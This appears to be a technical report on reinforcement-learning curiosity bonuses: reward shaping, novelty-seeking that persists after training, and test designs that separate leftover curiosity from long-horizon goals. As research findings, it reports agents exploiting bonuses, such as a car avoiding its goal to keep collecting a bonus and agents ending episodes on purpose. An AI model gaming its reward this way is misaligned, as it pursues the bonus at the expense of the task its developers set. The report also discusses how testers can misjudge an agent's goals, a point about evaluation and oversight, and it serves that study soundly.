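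In the result for learning algorithms, the best algorithm is the one that collects the most total discounted reward while learning. All the algorithms start with the same history, so the bonus changes every total by the same constant and the best algorithm stays the best. This matters when developers use an outer layer of training to produce a good learner. In one experiment, learners had ten pulls on two slot machines, one paying out 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. The outer layer received a bonus each time a learner pulled the machine that had paid out first. Used directly, the bonus produced learners that stuck with the first winner even when it was the worse machine. Training was faster when the bonus was used as a potential, and it still reached the best strategy.

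Most developers care more about the final policy, and here the cancellation is incomplete. Over an episode of N steps that starts at training step t, the bonus adds up to

γᴺ·φ(h_{t+N}) − φ(h_t)

The second term is fixed before the episode begins, but the first depends on what the policy does, so a policy could still give up task reward to finish with a higher φ. The result for policies therefore also requires that φ never falls during training and that it has an upper limit. Under these conditions φ eventually almost stops rising, and from then on a policy that maximises the mixed reward comes arbitrarily close to the best possible task reward.

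By the same argument, before that point the bonus can make the best policy give up at most γᴺ times the amount by which φ can still rise. If γ = 0.99, episodes last 200 steps and φ can rise by 10 more units, the limit is about 1.3 units per episode.

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate the conditions with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. Here φ is the number of different levers tried, and γ is 0.9. After 20 levers, pulling a new one adds 0.9 × 21 − 20 = −1.1 to the reward, while pulling an old one adds 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2. The new lever is better by 0.9, which is enough to encourage exploration but too little to outweigh a known reward of 10. Once the agent has tried all 100 levers, every pull adds −10, so the bonus no longer favours any lever. Agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without it, and still settled on the rewarding lever. A conventional bonus for varied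 pulls made agents keep switching between the rewarding lever and the others.

The constant penalty of −10 also shows why the proof assumes episodes of equal length. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the remaining penalties by ending an episode early, so in a game it might have a reason to die. If episodes vary in length, the program has to add the remaining penalties at the final step.

Lidayan and colleagues did this in *Mountain Car*, where the car loses a point every step until it leaves the valley or 200 steps have passed. They first tried a direct bonus for distance from the valley floor. The car learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have ended the bonus. Using the current distance as a potential removed this incentive but didn't help the car learn, possibly because it was penalized whenever it rolled back down. When they instead used the greatest distance the car had reached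 so far in training, it explored further early on and learned to reach the goal sooner.

### Converting curiosity

Prediction error doesn't meet the conditions for a history potential, because it rises when the agent looks at a noisy TV and falls when it looks away. Lidayan and colleagues replace it with two separate potentials:

- **Unfamiliar states.** The first potential is the error of a fixed model that predicts features of the current state, much as in RND. It draws the agent towards unfamiliar places, but the agent can't profit by staying there.
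- **A better forward model.** The second is the best accuracy that the forward model has reached so far on a fixed set of test cases. It can only rise, and it has a limit, so watching a TV can't keep increasing it.

The program can replace the fixed model and the test cases from time to time so that the agent doesn't run out of things to explore. It must do this only between episodes and keep each set of test cases at least until the second potential levels off.

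The team compared the two kinds of curiosity in a row of eight positions, with a reward at the far end and a TV near the start. With a large enough weight on ordinary curiosity, the agent reliably watched the TV and earned almost no task reward. With the converted bonus, it learned to collect the reward sooner than an agent with no bonus. However, the test favoured the converted bonus, because the researchers wrote the fixed model by hand and gave it larger errors in the far half of the row, so the first potential already drew the agent towards the reward.

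### A task where novelty bonuses make no difference

Ordinary bonuses change the best policy in some tasks but can't in others. Malegaonkar and colleagues prove that they can't in a memory task where the agent sees ten symbols, one at a time, and then has to repeat them in reverse order. The first mistake ends the episode. The agent can't choose what it sees and can affect only how long the episode lasts.

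If a bonus is never negative and depends only on the observations so far, an agent that gets seven symbols right collects at least as much bonus as it would with six right, because it sees everything it would have seen with six, and more. It also earns more task reward. The best policies for the mixed reward are therefore exactly the best policies for the task, however large β is. In experiments, neither E3B nor NovelD changed the success rate by more than 8 percentage points, and nearly all the differences were indistinguishable from zero.

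The proof needs a further condition if the agent receives its reward, a tenth of a point per correct symbol, only when the episode ends. A short-sighted agent might then make a mistake on purpose to end the episode and get a smaller reward sooner. With ten symbols, a γ above 0.9 rules this out, but at γ = 0.5 the best policy without a bonus is to fail after one or two correct symbols. A large enough bonus for each further observation would keep that agent going to the end, and a tester could easily mistake its persistence for patience.

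### Where training can still go wrong

All these guarantees concern the best policy, and training may stop well short of it. Malegaonkar and colleagues ran another version of the invisible-path maze with a penalty of 1/128 of a point for each step off the path. Reaching the goal still earned a full point, and they argue that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because the agent can avoid it. But without a bonus, every agent learned to stay on known safe squares, and none reached the goal in 20 million steps. With either bonus, the two best types of network succeeded in more than half of their episodes. NovelD's average bonus per step was only about a third of the penalty, so it can't have worked simply by outweighing the penalty.

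Potential-based bonuses can also affect the outcome of training. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that using them is closely related to changing a learner's initial value estimates. Different initial estimates don't change which policy is best, but they can change which policy a limited amount of training finds.

The guarantee also weakens when a learning algorithm plans only a limited number of steps ahead. Lidayan and colleagues show that an algorithm that maximises the mixed reward over k steps loses at most

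2γᵏ·(φ_max + R_max·γ/(1 − γ))

where φ_max and R_max are the largest sizes of the potential and the task reward. With γ = 0.99, potentials up to 10 and rewards up to 1, the limit is about 0.01 units for k = 1,000. For k = 100 it is about 80, when even the best algorithm could earn no more than 100 in total.

A potential-based bonus can also make a short-sighted agent seem patient. In the earlier choice between 4 now and 1,000 on the sixth step, suppose that taking the 4 ends the task. The designer sets each state's potential to its true long-term value at γ = 0.9, which is 0.9⁵ × 1,000 = 590 at the start and 656 after one step of waiting. Waiting for one step then earns 0.9 × 656 − 590 = 0, while taking the 4 earns 4 − 590 = −586, so even an agent that considers only its next reward will wait. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the agent discounts at the same rate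 as the bonus. A tester would therefore overestimate how far ahead the agent looks, as with the count bonus in the same test.

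## What remains of curiosity after training

Freezing an agent's parameters and switching off its bonus don't undo what the bonus taught it. Whether the agent keeps seeking novelty depends on where training stored that tendency and how much the bonus had faded before the freeze.

### Habits and live responses

Residual curiosity can take two forms. The first is a fixed habit of visiting a place that was once novel. For example, an agent that learned to visit the east wing of a building when it was unfamiliar may keep going there after training, although it has now been there a thousand times. The second is a live response to novelty. An agent may have learned to enter whichever rooms it hasn't yet entered in the current episode. It would do this even in a building it had never seen, and would stop seeking out each room after visiting it.

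A policy can show a live response only if it has some information about what the agent has already done. A frozen network that receives only the current image will respond to a second visit exactly as it did to the first, unless the agent has left a visible trace, such as an open door. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested a network without memory in their invisible-path maze. With the E3B bonus, which depends on what the agent has seen in the current episode, the network's success rate fell from 6 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

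### Where the tendency can persist

The simplest place for curiosity to remain is in the policy's own weights. Training on the mixed reward makes actions that earned a bonus more likely, and they stay more likely after the weights are frozen. This probably leaves the agent with fixed habits, such as heading for a certain room or touching a certain kind of object. For example, an RND agent frozen while it was still dancing with skulls would probably continue to do so.

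A value function can also still include the bonus after the bonus ends. Q-learning agents choose the action with the highest estimated value, and if they trained on the mixed reward, those estimates include bonuses. The earlier agent could earn 1 unit per step from its task or a weighted bonus of 1.5 from watching a noisy TV. Suppose γ = 0 and the developer removes the bonus but continues training, so that each look lowers the TV's estimated value by a tenth. The estimate falls from 1.5 to 1.35, 1.22, 1.09 and then 0.98, which is below the task's value of 1, so the agent returns to its task after four looks. If the developer instead freezes the agent when the bonus ends, the estimate stays at 1.5 and the agent watches the TV indefinitely.

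Planners behave differently because they work out what to do at each decision. The planner in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* scores possible futures by task reward plus expected information gain. If a developer deletes the information-gain term, such a planner should stop seeking novelty at once. If the term stays, the planner's behaviour depends on whether its model of the environment is still learning. A frozen model never becomes more certain, so a room it was uncertain about when it was frozen would keep its bonus however often the agent visited, much like a noisy TV.

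Some agents also receive the bonus as an input, alongside the image. A frozen network can then still respond to the bonus, for example by continuing down a corridor while the bonus stays high and turning back when it drops. This lasts as long as a program keeps computing the bonus, even if nobody uses it as a reward.

Finally, a policy may have its own memory, as a recurrent network does in the internal state it carries from one step to the next. This state keeps changing after the weights are frozen, so the network can detect what is new within an episode without any bonus program. Its live response to novelty should start afresh whenever the memory resets.

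However, memory doesn't guarantee a live response. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with memory to maximise task reward on 128 mazes whose walls and goal were invisible. It solved 85 per cent of them but did about as well as a random policy in new mazes. An agent can solve the training mazes by using its memory to work out which one it is in, then following a route it has learned.

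### Lifelong and episodic bonuses

A lifelong bonus measures novelty relative to all of training, so it normally fades as the agent gains experience. Late in training the task reward dominates, and further learning can correct the detours that the bonus encouraged. An episodic bonus measures novelty relative to the current episode and returns to full strength at the start of the next, so training never reaches a stage where only the task reward matters. The agent in the earlier two-action example would give up its 24 units of task reward only once with a lifelong count, but in every sufficiently long episode with an episodic count.

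Designers accept this because lifelong bonuses often fail when the environment changes from one episode to the next. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) describes a game in which an episodic bonus kept working even when no map repeated, while a lifelong one failed. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), which introduced E3B, found that three other well-known methods for changing environments, including RIDE and NovelD, failed to learn at all without their episodic counts. The bonuses that work best in varied environments are therefore also the most likely to leave an agent still responding to novelty after training, because it can't collect an episodic bonus in a new maze by repeating an old route.

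An episodic bonus can also make an agent ignore a place it has never seen. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, give an example with four places. From A, the agent can go to B and then move back and forth between B and C, or go to D and stay there. With an episodic bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a place in the current episode, six steps on the first route earn about 4.6 and six steps on the second about 3.6. The policy that earns the most bonus therefore goes to B in every episode and never visits D, even if D is the only place still new. Parisi and colleagues avoid this by resetting the visit counts at random moments, on average once every 1,000 steps, instead of at the start of each episode.

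### Never Give Up

The agent in Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues' *Never Give Up* (2020) has a bonus designed to last throughout training. The program computes it as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, it empties a memory of the situations the agent has encountered.
2. At each step, a network condenses the current observation into a short list of inverse-dynamics features, which tend to leave out whatever the agent can't influence.
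3. The program finds the k entries in memory that are closest to this list and gives each a similarity of ε/(d²/d_m² + ε). Here d is the distance to the entry, d_m² is a running average of the squared distance to neighbours, and ε is 0.001. An identical entry has a similarity of 1, and one at a typical distance has about 0.001.
4. The similarities add up to an approximate count, n, of earlier visits in this episode. The episodic bonus is about 1/√n.
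5. The program multiplies this by a lifelong factor, which it calculates from an RND error and keeps between 1 and 5.
6. It adds the current list to the memory.

Suppose k is 10. If all ten neighbours are at a typical distance, n is about 0.01 and the episodic bonus is about 10. If one of them is identical to the current situation, the bonus is about 1, and if four are identical, it is about 0.5. So a single earlier visit removes about 90 per cent of the bonus, but only until the next episode.

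Because the lifelong factor can't fall below 1, it can amplify the episodic bonus but never remove it. The agent still earns the full episodic bonus the first time it enters a room in an episode, even if it has visited that room in thousands of earlier episodes. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues conclude that the bonus will always partly drive the learned policy, and that the exploratory behaviour is encoded in the value function and "cannot be easily turned off". They therefore trained a family of policies with different bonus weights, including zero.

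This agent's curiosity can also persist outside its value function. Its network has a recurrent memory and receives the latest bonus as an input. The evaluation program still computes the bonus at every step and feeds it to the network. A tester could therefore see the agent respond to novelty as it encounters it during evaluation, although it earns no reward there that it can learn from.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues observed such a response in a maze game with no task reward. Each episode had a new maze, so an agent couldn't memorise routes. The walls changed colour at random at every step, and touching one ended the episode. An agent with a single policy learned to follow each branch as far as it could, then backtrack, often for a few dozen steps, to reach an unexplored one. An agent with an RND bonus learned only to avoid the walls, since the changing colours kept looking new even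 if it moved back and forth between two squares. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the first agent's memory from the effect of receiving the bonus as an input.

The effect of having only one, permanently curious policy varied greatly across ordinary games. In *Pong*, the agent with this policy scored −9.4, while the same learning algorithm without the bonus scored 20.9, close to the maximum of 21. In *Q\*bert*, the curious agent scored 684,700, compared with 415,600 without the bonus. Like the agent stuck in the doorway, the *Pong* agent may never have learned to win the points it missed. A version trained with several policies but no game score did about as badly in *Pong*, at −8.4.

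### Frozen policies in new places

The clearest tests stop all learning and put the trained policy somewhere new. Parisi and colleagues did this with realistic 3D scans of homes. They trained agents on bonuses alone for 2 million steps in one apartment, then measured how much of seven unfamiliar scenes each agent covered in 500 steps. Their bonus, C-BET, rewards both rarely visited situations and rare changes to the environment, such as a door opening. The C-BET policy visited more than twice as many places as any policy trained with an older bonus, such as RND or simple counts. In many scenes, those older policies did worse than random actions.

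Parisi and colleagues also trained agents in three small grid worlds and tested them in ten, seven of them new. Policies trained with RND or prediction error again behaved almost at random. The team attributes this to the simplicity of the worlds, which the prediction models learned so quickly that the bonus disappeared before the policies had learned to explore. A bonus that fades early may therefore leave little curiosity behind. The C-BET policy picked up keys and opened doors even in unfamiliar worlds, which could be a response to the new surroundings or just a habit of using keys and doors.

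Zisselman and colleagues provide better evidence that a trained agent still responds to novelty as it encounters it. They gave a recurrent agent no task reward, only a bonus at each step for being far from the places it had already visited in that episode. After training on 200 levels of each of three games, they compared how much bonus the agent's behaviour would earn on training levels and on new ones. They also measured how much worse agents trained for task reward did on new levels.

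| Game | Drop on new levels, trained to explore (%) | Drop on new levels, trained for task reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Maze* | 1.7 | 38.8 |
| *Jumper* | 8.5 | 27.5 |
| *Miner* | 4.3 | 13.1 |

Exploration transferred much better than the pursuit of task reward, probably because an agent can memorise a route to a goal more easily than it can memorise a way of exploring many different levels. In *Maze*, the exploring agent visited every square it could reach except the goal, because reaching the goal would have ended the episode. The agent had never been rewarded for reaching the goal, so it wasn't giving up anything it had learned to collect, although an observer would have seen it walk past the only reward in the maze.

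Residual curiosity can also increase task reward. In another test by Malegaonkar and colleagues, an agent had to walk down a corridor to a junction and choose the branch that matched an object near the start. It could see only a few squares, so it had to go and look at the object first. Without a bonus, three types of network with memory chose correctly 49 or 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. After training with E3B, they chose correctly 91 to 98 per cent of the time. These networks never received the bonus as an input, so what they had learned was stored in their weights and relied on their memory. The detour to the object was worthwhile for its value of information, so the task reward alone would have been a reason to keep it.

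Other results are harder to interpret. After training on bonuses alone in a single fixed maze, the agents in *RIDE* got as far as the sixth to tenth room, while a random policy never left the first. In mazes that changed every episode, the older bonuses produced much less efficient exploration. One possible explanation is that agents in the fixed maze had learned a fixed route, but the older bonuses may also have been worse at training agents in changing mazes. Burda and colleagues moved curious agents from one level of *Super Mario Bros.* to others and found that some of their skills transferred. But the agents kept receiving the curiosity bonus and learning from it on the new levels, so the experiment didn't test what remains without it.

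There is therefore little direct evidence that agents still give up reward to explore after training ends. The frozen explorers had never trained on task reward, and the tests of agents trained on both rewards measured success, not novelty-seeking. None of these experiments gave a frozen agent a choice between a reward it reliably collected and an unfamiliar place that offered none. The experiments show that novelty-seeking can survive the end of training, but not how much task reward an agent will still give up for it.

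Some developers deliberately keep the exploration policy. Zisselman and colleagues froze one and combined it with several policies trained for task reward. When these policies agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the exploration policy takes over. The combined agent solved 83 per cent of new mazes, compared with 66 per cent for the best earlier method.

Parisi and colleagues added their frozen explorer to a new policy, which then learned a task. The explorer and the task network each score every action, and the agent chooses according to the sum. Suppose the explorer scores a door 2 points above the goal, and the task network scores the goal 3 points above the door. If scores are converted into probabilities in the usual way, an agent choosing between the two would pick the door 27 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent without the explorer. Further training can outweigh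 the explorer's scores, and Parisi and colleagues suggest shrinking them if exploration conflicts with the task.

### Fading the bonus

Many developers reduce the bonus weight β as training goes on. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) gives the standard view that the policy comes to pursue almost only task reward as the bonus approaches zero, though the developer may have to reduce the weight deliberately. *CDE* (2025) compared four weight schedules for a language model that earned a bonus based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model's own text was. The three schedules that reduced the weight all gave higher accuracy than the constant one. With a constant weight, the randomness of the model's choices kept fluctuating.

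Some schedules never reach zero. In *CURIO* (2026), the weight at epoch τ of E is

β₀ · max(α, ½[1 + cos(πτ/E)])

where β₀ is the initial weight and α sets a floor. If α were 0.1, the weight would fall for about 80 per cent of training and then stay at a tenth of its starting value. The last updates would still favour curiosity.

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) used evolutionary algorithms to choose how the weights of three bonuses changed during training. The agent received these bonuses on top of the task reward: one for causing any change in its own position or state, one for novelty (1/√n) and one for being close to the goal. The algorithms set each bonus's weight at five points during training, 15 weights in all. For each candidate schedule, the program trained an agent from scratch and scored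 it on task reward alone. Four evolutionary algorithms each ran for 15 generations in each of two grid worlds.

Novelty had the largest weight at the start of every evolved schedule, but the later weights varied. In the first world, novelty also had the largest weight at the end of three of the four schedules. The best schedule scored 0.744 and gave the largest weight to closeness to the goal in the final third, but a schedule that weighted novelty most throughout scored almost as well, at 0.730. Task reward alone gave 0.668. In the second world, the two schedules that weighted novelty most throughout scored only 0.266, against 0.871 for task reward alone, and seven of their ten training runs scored zero.

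These results don't show how curious the agents still were. The published curves show each weight as a share of the total, so novelty could have the largest share even if the total bonus was very small. The count bonus also shrinks with repeated visits. At the highest weight the search allowed, an agent earned about 0.03 for reaching a new situation and 0.003 for its hundredth visit. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba measured only task reward, so a high score means that any remaining novelty-seeking did little to reduce reward in that task.

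Fading the bonus should remove a detour if training continues long enough afterwards, the agent still encounters the situation, and the detour reduces its task reward. Any of these conditions can fail. An agent that rarely sees a certain corridor late in training has few chances to unlearn its preference for it. The loss of reward may also be small. At γ = 0.999, ten extra steps on the way to a reward reduce its discounted value by only 1 per cent, which random variation between episodes could easily hide. If a detour doesn't reduce task reward at all, training on that reward gives the agent no reason to unlearn it.

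Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest adjusting the weight automatically, so that the agent stops exploring once exploration no longer improves its task policy. They note that this is hard because the adjustment would have to match how fast that policy learns.

### Random actions

A frozen agent can also wander because it still chooses its actions partly at random. Many training methods include an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several actions. If developers then sample actions from the frozen policy, as they usually do with a language model's text, some of its choices will be unpredictable. An agent that wanders for this reason isn't seeking novelty, and it usually explores more slowly than one that is. In a corridor of 20 squares, an agent that steps forwards or backwards at random needs about 400 steps on average to reach the far end, while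 one that heads for unvisited squares needs 20.

Randomness and exploration can each occur without the other. In the invisible-path maze with a penalty, the agents that never left the known safe squares still chose their actions there very randomly. Zisselman and colleagues trained an explorer to spread its visits over many places rather than its probability over many actions, and its memory allowed it to do this without acting at random.

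A tester can remove the sampling noise by making the frozen agent always take its most probable action. Novelty-seeking that works through memory should survive this. But an agent without memory may have learned to explore by choosing at random between two corridors, and it would now take the same one in every episode. The tester would then underestimate how much the agent had learned to explore during training.

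## When leftover curiosity looks like a long-horizon goal

Suppose an agent can collect 1 unit of reward where it stands, or give up that unit to enter a room it has never seen. The room gives 10 units, but only after 20 steps. The agent enters the room. Its choice is equally consistent with planning at least 20 steps ahead and with being drawn to new rooms.

### One sacrifice, two explanations

A far-sighted agent compares 1 unit now with 10 units discounted over 20 steps. It enters if

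10·γ²⁰ > 1

which is true when γ is above about 0.89. An agent with γ = 0 gives the later payment no weight, but it also enters if the weighted bonus for the new room, β·r_int, is more than 1. A frozen agent no longer receives the bonus, but it will make the same choice if training left it acting as though a new room were worth more than 1 unit.

Many agents could fall between these two cases. An agent that places value w on the room's novelty enters when w + 10·γ²⁰ is more than 1, so even a small positive w lowers the γ it needs to enter.

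| Value placed on novelty, w | Lowest γ at which the agent enters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 |
| more than 1 | 0 |

A tester who leaves novelty out of the calculation will conclude in every case that γ is at least 0.89. If a far-sighted agent and a curious one would both almost certainly enter, seeing the agent enter should not change the tester's odds between the two.

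*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness and optimism, and had a program infer from their behaviour what they wanted. When the program assumed that a biased person was rational apart from random slips, its conclusions could be worse than its guess before seeing any behaviour. It did better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. None of the simulated biases was curiosity, but the same reasoning suggests that a tester inferring an agent's goal should allow for novelty-seeking, even with only a rough guess at its strength.

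### Exploring because the answer is useful

An agent that doesn't value novelty for its own sake may still enter the room because what it finds could help it earn more reward later. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as the extra reward the best possible learner can expect because of what it has observed. By this definition, searching an empty part of a maze has some value because it leaves a smaller area to search, while watching a noisy TV has none because nothing on the screen helps the learner earn more reward.

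Their caterpillar, which can eat its weed for 21 units per step or pay 5 to go to a bush that is better one time in ten, shows how the calculation works. A good bush gives 150 units per step and any other is bare, but the caterpillar must try it to find out. With γ = 0.95:

- Staying is worth 21/(1 − 0.95) = 420.
- If the bush has food, the caterpillar stays there, which is worth 150/(1 − 0.95) = 3,000 from the moment it arrives.
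- If the bush is bare, the caterpillar wastes a step, pays 5 to go back and then eats the weed, which is worth about 374 from the moment it arrives.
- Checking the bush is therefore worth −5 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374), or about 600.

The caterpillar should go, and with these rewards it should go for any γ above about 0.82. But on nine trips in ten, it fails and ends up back on its weed, having lost 73 units before discounting from three missed meals and two journeys. A tester who watched one of these failed trips would see the caterpillar give up a guaranteed reward to visit a new place with nothing in it, which is also what leftover curiosity would look like.

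A high γ isn't enough to produce this behaviour. Lidayan and colleagues also consider a learner that plans with its current beliefs but ignores that it will learn on the way. At γ = 0.95, it values moving to the bush for good at 280 and staying on the weed at 420, so it never leaves. It doesn't consider going, looking and coming back. Common reinforcement learning algorithms don't account for the value of information either, which is one reason designers add bonuses. An agent that doesn't explore may therefore have a high γ but plan poorly for its own learning.

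Training can also produce agents that explore for information without ever receiving a bonus. The usual approach is meta-training, in which an outer layer of training improves a learner over many tasks. In the two-machine experiment by Lidayan and colleagues, the learner was a recurrent network that received as input which machine it had last pulled, the resulting reward and the number of pulls remaining. When the outer layer used task reward alone, the network tried both machines too often at first and gradually learned to explore less. RL², a method from 2016, also uses meta-training.

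Whether a meta-trained agent learns to give up early reward depends on how its training adds up reward. Suppose each task consists of ten games on the same map. An agent that collects the nearest reward scores 5 in every game, for a total of 50. Another agent spends the first game searching and scores nothing, then scores 8 in each of the other nine, for a total of 72. If the outer layer maximises the total, it reinforces searching in the first game. A tester who saw only that game might conclude that the agent had a strong curiosity bonus. If the outer layer scored each game separately, it would penalise the search.

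### Novelty as a goal in its own right

Training with a bonus could also leave an agent with a goal of reaching new places, which it pursues by planning. Such an agent might skip a slightly unfamiliar room now to reach a new building later, or give up reward to keep a route open, whereas an agent with only a habit of exploring enters a new room when it comes across one.

Such an agent would be both curious and far-sighted, so a tester would be wrong to treat the two as alternatives. If it accepted losses now for novelty far in the future, its goal would count as a long-horizon objective. It could also raise the concern that Carlsmith describes, because that argument depends on the agent caring about consequences after the episode, whether or not they involve reward.

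Behaviour alone may not reveal a long-horizon goal. RND agents also cross familiar ground to reach something new, so a long walk towards novelty is weak evidence of one. It would be stronger evidence if an agent reached something new by a method training had never rewarded, such as pushing a box under a window to climb through when the usual door was locked. The experiments on frozen explorers described above didn't test for this.

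### When a tester is likely to be misled

The main danger is a test that always puts the larger, later reward behind something the agent hasn't seen. Novelty and delay then occur together, and repeating the test in new rooms, however many times, won't separate them. Testers often build new surroundings so that an agent can't rely on memorised routes. This is good practice, but it can make the problem worse because it makes everything in the test novel.

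Testers are also more likely to mistake leftover curiosity for a long-horizon goal if the agent's bonus restarted every episode than if it faded long before training ended. If developers gave the agent weighted bonuses of about 2 units for new rooms, a test in which it gives up only 1 unit of reward can't rule out curiosity. A tester who receives only the finished agent may not know how large the bonus was or whether it restarted or faded.

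Finally, you can't tell from a single choice whether the agent's interest would fade. An agent that doesn't know what a room contains may be entering it to find out.

### Tests that separate the explanations

A two-by-two design varies novelty and later reward independently. The room is either new or familiar, and it gives either 10 units of reward after 20 steps or none. Entering always loses the agent 1 unit. The tester needs all four combinations, but a new room with no reward and a familiar room with a later reward are the most useful, and ordinary tests leave them out.

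The table gives each explanation's prediction for these four cases and for three further tests. The predictions assume that a far-sighted agent has a γ well above 0.89, and that an agent with residual curiosity still responds to novelty and values it at more than 1 unit.

| Test | Far-sighted, knows what the room holds | Far-sighted, doesn't know | Residual curiosity | Novelty as a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
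| New room, pays later | enters | enters if the odds seem good | enters | enters |
| New room, pays nothing | stays | enters if the odds seem good | enters | enters |
| Familiar room, pays later | enters | enters, because it has learned that the room pays | stays | stays |
| Familiar room, pays nothing | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| Same empty room, offered repeatedly in one episode | never enters | enters once | enters several times, then stops | stops and looks for somewhere newer |
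| Random display or learnable pattern, neither of any use | ignores both | ignores both once it knows they are useless | depends on the training bonus | depends on what the agent treats as new |
| New room, no time left to use what it learns | stays | stays | enters | enters |

A fixed habit is the exception to the curiosity column. It can take an agent into a familiar room that gives no reward, and this behavior matches the predictions in none of the columns.

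Real agents will probably respond to both novelty and later reward. Suppose an agent enters 95 per cent of new rooms that pay later, 80 per cent of new rooms that pay nothing, 20 per cent of familiar rooms that pay later and 5 per cent of familiar rooms that pay nothing. Novelty raises its entry rate by 75 percentage points, and later reward raises it by 15. An ordinary sacrifice test would have recorded only the 95 per cent rate for new rooms that pay later.

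The tester can get a better measurement by increasing the reward the agent must give up to enter a room until it refuses. If an agent will give up at most 1.2 units to enter a familiar room that yields 10 units after 20 steps, its γ is about 0.90. If it will give up at most 2 units when the room is new, the extra 0.8 is the value it places on novelty. A tester who used only the new room would estimate γ at about 0.92.

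The tester can also vary the delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 5.9 units after 5 steps, 1.2 after 20 and 0.15 after 40, so a far-sighted agent that knows the delay will give up less reward to enter as the delay grows. A curious agent with γ = 0 will give up the same amount whatever the delay. If that amount is 2 units, the tester would estimate γ at 0.72 from the 5-step test and 0.96 from the 40-step test, and the mismatch would show that the agent isn't entering for the delayed reward.

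Repeated visits to an empty room can distinguish a curious agent from a far-sighted one that only wants to know what is inside, but only within one episode. Suppose each entry means giving up 1 unit of reward, and novelty is worth 2/√n to the curious agent on its nth visit. The curious agent enters three times and then stops, while the far-sighted agent stops after one look. If memory resets between episodes, the far-sighted agent will again not know what the room holds, so it may look again in every episode, as a curious agent would.

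An agent's response to random novelty can distinguish leftover curiosity from exploration for information, depending on which bonus the developers used. Count and prediction-error bonuses can favour a random display over useful information, as in the alarm example. Viteri and colleagues find a similar fault in a reward for spreading visits over many states. In their three-state example, every policy that maximises this reward passes up an action that would reveal an unknown fact, chooses an uninformative random state and stays there. If an agent prefers the random display even when the missing fact would help it earn task reward, leftover curiosity is the better explanation.

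Choosing the informative option is harder to interpret, because bonuses for learning progress or information gain also favour it. The tester can then add a learnable pattern that is irrelevant to the agent's task. An agent that knows the pattern is irrelevant and explores only for reward should ignore it, while one with leftover curiosity from a learning-progress bonus may stop to study it.

### Telling the agent, or ending the episode

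A far-sighted agent that doesn't know what a room contains can have good reason to enter it, even if the room turns out to be empty. Suppose the agent believes a new room has a 30 per cent chance of giving 10 units of reward after 20 steps. Entering is then worth 3·γ²⁰ units, which is more than the 1 unit the agent gives up to enter if γ is above about 0.95. At γ = 0.99, entering is worth about 2.5 units. The agent would enter whether or not this particular room held a reward, so entering an empty room doesn't show that it is curious.

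Telling the agent that the room is empty removes this reason. The caterpillar would stay on its weed if it knew the bush was bare. If it always knew beforehand whether the bush was bare, its expected return would rise from 600 to about 662, because it would make only the trips that increased its return.

The tester can't simply show the room to an agent that doesn't use language, because the visit would also make the room familiar. The tester can use a signal instead. The agent might first learn that rooms with blue doors lead to reward later and rooms with red doors never do. The tester then puts a red door on a room the agent has never entered. A far-sighted agent that has learned the signal should stay where it is, but a curious one should still go in. The tester also has to check that the agent uses the signal, for example by confirming that it prefers blue doors to red ones when both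 rooms are familiar.

A tester can tell a language model how much time it has, but the model may not act on that information. *EconEvals* (2025) told models that they would have 100 attempts at a task, and in one version also that only their best attempt would count. Neither statement consistently led them to explore more. If a model doesn't use this information, the tester can't learn much by telling it that it has more or less time.

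Ending the episode soon after the choice also makes information less useful. If only five steps remain, a reward due in 20 steps can't arrive, and the agent has little time to use anything it learns. This can affect the choice only if the agent can detect that the end is near, for instance from a clock among its inputs.

An agent that enters the room with no time left in the episode may be acting out of harmless curiosity. It may also have a goal that extends beyond the episode and expect to use the information afterwards, which would be more worrying for safety. The tester can reduce this ambiguity by combining the two methods, so that the agent knows both that the room is useless and that the episode is about to end.

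### The Horizon Task

Psychologists have a standard experiment that varies how much time people have left to use what they learn. Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced it in 2014 as the Horizon Task. Its logic is easiest to see in a simple case. A familiar slot machine always pays 1 unit, and a new one pays 3 units with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The new machine pays the same every time, so one try reveals which kind it is. With N choices left, trying it changes the expected total by

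0.2 × 2N − 0.8 = 0.4N − 0.8

Trying the new machine loses 0.4 units on average with one choice left, but gains 1.6 with six left. A player who wants information in order to earn more later should try the machine only in the longer game. A player who also values novelty at more than 0.4 units will try it in both.

The real task uses random payments, and *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. A person plays many short games, each with two slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. The experimenter dictates the first four choices to control what the person knows. In some games the person sees each machine twice, and in others one machine once and the other three times. The person then makes either one free choice or six. The analysis focuses on the first free choice, because until then the one-choice and six-choice games provide the same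 information.

That choice distinguishes two ways of exploring. In *directed exploration*, people favour the machine they have seen less often. In *random exploration*, their choices become more variable and depend less on which machine has paid more so far. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) counts it as random exploration when a person who has seen both machines equally often chooses the one with the lower average payout.

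Some people like the unknown and others avoid it, and this affects their first free choice both in short games, which have only one, and in long games, which have more. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* notes that using each person's short games as a baseline for their long ones controls for such differences. For an agent, a constant taste for novelty should likewise appear in both kinds of game, while exploration to gain information for later use should increase with the number of choices left.

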